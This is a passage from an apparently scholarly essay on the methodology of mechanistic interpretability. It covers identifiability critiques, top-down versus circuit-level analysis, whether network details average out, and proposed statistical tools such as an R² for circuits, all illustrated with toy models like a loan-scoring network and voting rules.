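Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often claims go beyond their evidence. Readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence supported. But the study judged claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use by convention. Joshi and colleagues attribute the result to the field's immature terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

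Joshi and colleagues also respond to a more practical view, attributed to Nanda and others, that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goal and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail at the real goal. This reply is strong if researchers want to know how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested, but it matters less to an engineer whose future inputs will resemble the test inputs.

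Causal methods have demanding assumptions of their own. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. They provably recover the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But even with more pairs, they can't separate concepts that always change together, like sentiment and topic in the earlier example.

### Finding the actual algorithm

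Some researchers hold the realist view that a trained network carries out a particular algorithm and that interpretability research should aim to find it. The modular addition network is a good example for them, because an explanation that only happened to match its outputs would be unlikely to work as a replacement for its parts, let alone improve its performance.

*The Dead Salmons* doesn't deny that such algorithms exist, but argues that a realist needs evidence that singles one out. Identifiability therefore matters even more to a realist than to someone who only wants a useful summary. Preferring simple explanations doesn't always help, as the example of the two redundant pathways showed.

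Realists could answer that a tie reflects only the limits of the tests. If a network has two pathways, both are real and the full description includes both. Nothing about the network is hidden in principle, since researchers can read every weight.

This answers the pathways example well, but it doesn't deal with descriptions at different levels. Some of the competing logic-gate readings of the XOR networks differed only in where the researchers drew the line between "on" and "off", and more measurements wouldn't settle where to draw it. So a realist also has to say which level of description counts as the algorithm.

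### Studying networks from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a step-by-step account of a large network is possible. They compare neural networks to the weather and the human mind, which meteorologists and most psychologists study through higher-level patterns rather than molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron.

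They also argue that an advanced model is too large to capture in an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. Its weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should be possible to make the model far smaller. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, researchers would have solved the problem long ago.

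Their third argument is the field's track record. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one of BERT's neurons, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different data set. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results, including a test in which they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

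Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Their main evidence is that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that the organisation of the components reveals more than any single component does.

The argument from size is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour on a limited set of inputs, which is what most circuit studies attempt. Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that short explanations lose the edge cases, where many of the risks are. They are right, but top-down summaries lose edge cases too. A pattern that accounts for most of the variation across many neurons can easily leave out an event that happens once in 10,000 inputs.

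The objections that Joshi and colleagues raise about steering also apply to representation engineering. If adding a direction to the activations makes a model more honest, the researcher has found a way to control honesty, but the direction may mix several concepts, and the model may not use it without the intervention. A top-down method therefore needs the same tests as a bottom-up one before it can support a claim about how the model works.

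The track record can also be disputed. Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories is rising fast, even though responses to the field still range from scepticism to dismissal. The cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott list are good reasons to distrust early results, but they don't show that the remaining problems are unsolvable.

### When details average out

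There is a more general reason why statistics might work for gases but not for computers. Astronomers can predict a planet's path without knowing where its atoms are, because the details average out. In a computer, changing one bit can change the entire output. If neural networks are like computers in this respect, any summary that discards details may discard one that greatly affects the output.

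Suppose 101 people each vote yes or no at random, and the majority wins. Changing one person's vote changes the outcome only if the other 100 votes are evenly split, which happens about 8 percent of the time. With 10,001 voters, the chance falls to about 0.8 percent. An opinion poll can therefore predict the result quite well.

Now suppose the outcome is yes whenever the number of yes votes is odd. Changing any vote changes the outcome, and someone who knows 100 of the 101 votes can still only guess. Both systems have the same 101 inputs, so size alone doesn't determine whether details average out. The mean dimension from sensitivity analysis (the average number of inputs per term) is about 8 for majority rule and 101 for the odd-or-even rule.

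Statisticians have proved that details stop mattering in some systems that are far from random. Maleki and colleagues describe an imaging problem in which researchers record the same signal through several random masks. The table of measurements is highly structured, but many estimators have nearly the same error as they would with a much more random table that stretches signals by the same amounts. But the proofs cover only some cases, such as estimators that minimise a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Neural networks generally don't minimise such a loss, and the theorems concern the estimators' overall error rather than a network's answer to a particular question.

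Evidence is mixed on how much the details of a network matter. Some networks still work after entire layers are removed, which suggests that many details are dispensable. But subtle changes to an input can change the prediction of a classifier that isn't robust. Results for the video game processor were also mixed, since most lesions either had no visible effect or stopped all three games.

A network can also survive damage because it has backup components, rather than because it averages many small contributions. If thousands of components each contribute a little, removing more of them should reduce performance gradually, but if a few components are exact backups for one another, performance may not change until the last one is gone. Researchers could test these predictions by removing random groups of components of increasing size and measuring one narrow ability at a time.

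Researchers could also test a proposed summary with interchange interventions, by swapping activations between inputs with the same summary value and checking whether the output stays the same. In the loan network, income fails this test because applicants with the same income can get different decisions. Income minus twice the debt passes. For a language model, the test would have to include rare inputs, since a summary could work on ordinary text and fail in the cases that matter most.

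A third test would compare networks of different sizes. If details average out, changing a typical component should have less effect in larger networks, just as one vote has less effect in a larger electorate under majority rule. If some components can still determine the output on their own in large networks, researchers will have to find them individually.

*the limited upside of interpretability* also raises the possibility that an advanced AI agent acting in an environment is computationally irreducible, so that the most efficient way to predict its behaviour in general is to run it in that exact environment. Coarser models might still make reliable predictions, but only about limited aspects of its behaviour. Irreducibility would rule out a general shortcut, but some facts about the agent could still be established without running it. In the loan network, for example, we can know that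 more debt never raises a score without calculating one.

### Proposals for statisticians

In their review of high-dimensional statistics, Maleki and colleagues suggest several ways for statisticians to contribute to interpretability. One is a counterpart of R² for circuits, which would measure how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains. A simple version would be

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between circuit and model) / (variance of the model's scores)

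Suppose a model scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on four prompts, and the circuit alone scores 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The average squared difference is 0.005 and the variance of the model's scores is 0.05, so R² is 0.9. R² would be easier to compare across tasks than a raw difference in scores, because it accounts for how much the model's scores vary.

Researchers would have to calculate such a measure by running the circuit, not by fitting a regression to its activations. A regression of the loan scores on unit B has an R² of 0.92, although unit B has no effect on them. Even when calculated by running the circuit, the measure gives each of two redundant pathways a perfect score.

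The review also suggests using graphical models and structured sparse regression to find circuits. A graphical model connects two variables if they are still related after the analyst accounts for all the others. Sparse regression selects a few variables that predict the output, and a structured version can keep or discard whole groups, such as all the connections into an attention head. Both methods could reduce a long list of components to a number researchers can test.

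Exact copies would cause problems for both methods. If two heads always have the same activation, once the analyst accounts for one, the other has no variation left to study. For sparse regression, suppose the output equals this shared activation. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict it perfectly, and if neither weight is negative, the usual penalty |w₁| + |w₂| is also 1. The regression therefore can't determine whether the network uses one head or both, but intervening on each head separately could.

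Other proposals involve measures of information and corrections for multiple testing, like the one missing from the original dead salmon analysis.

Statisticians could also help show when a search is impractical. Maleki and colleagues describe problems where the data contain enough information to find a hidden structure, but no known algorithm can find it in a reasonable time. One example is finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network. Nobody has shown that finding circuits in language models is this hard. If it is, a question could have a unique answer that researchers couldn't find in practice.

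### Choosing the variables

All these proposals assume that researchers have already chosen their variables, and critics object that this choice is subjective. Someone who claims that an attention head makes a model truthful has to decide what "truthful" means. It could mean that the model's answers match the facts, or that they match what the model would say in other contexts. Causal inference can estimate the head's effect on either, but it can't determine which one the researcher should have chosen. Restricting the analysis to linear maps or sparse features doesn't remove the choice, because those restrictions are assumptions too.

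The same activations can also have more than one correct description. Instead of units A and B, a researcher could describe the loan network with their sum and difference:

- P = A + B
- Q = A − B
- Score = (P + Q) / 2

This description is clumsier but just as accurate. In a dictionary learned from activations, such mixing could blend two concepts that a person would want to separate. Joshi and colleagues give the example of one method that learns separate features for speech and music, and another that fits equally well but mixes them.

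They reply that the available interactions limit what anyone can find out, but don't make the findings arbitrary. Two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, but a magnet distinguishes them. The person chooses to use the magnet, but the result depends on the filings. *The Dead Salmons* similarly holds that researchers are free to choose the questions and the kinds of explanation, but once they have chosen, which explanation fits best is an objective matter.

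Some findings also stay the same when we describe a network with different variables. In the loan network, raising unit B by 1 raises P by 1 and lowers Q by 1, so the score stays the same in both descriptions. Researchers can therefore look for findings that hold under every reasonable choice of variables, and say when a result depends on a particular choice.

This reply works best for variables with an exact definition. For a concept like truthfulness, people still have to judge whether the examples fit the label. Researchers can make those judgements easier to check by publishing the definition, the labelled examples and the instructions given to the people or models that labelled them. Others can then test whether the result still holds under a different definition.
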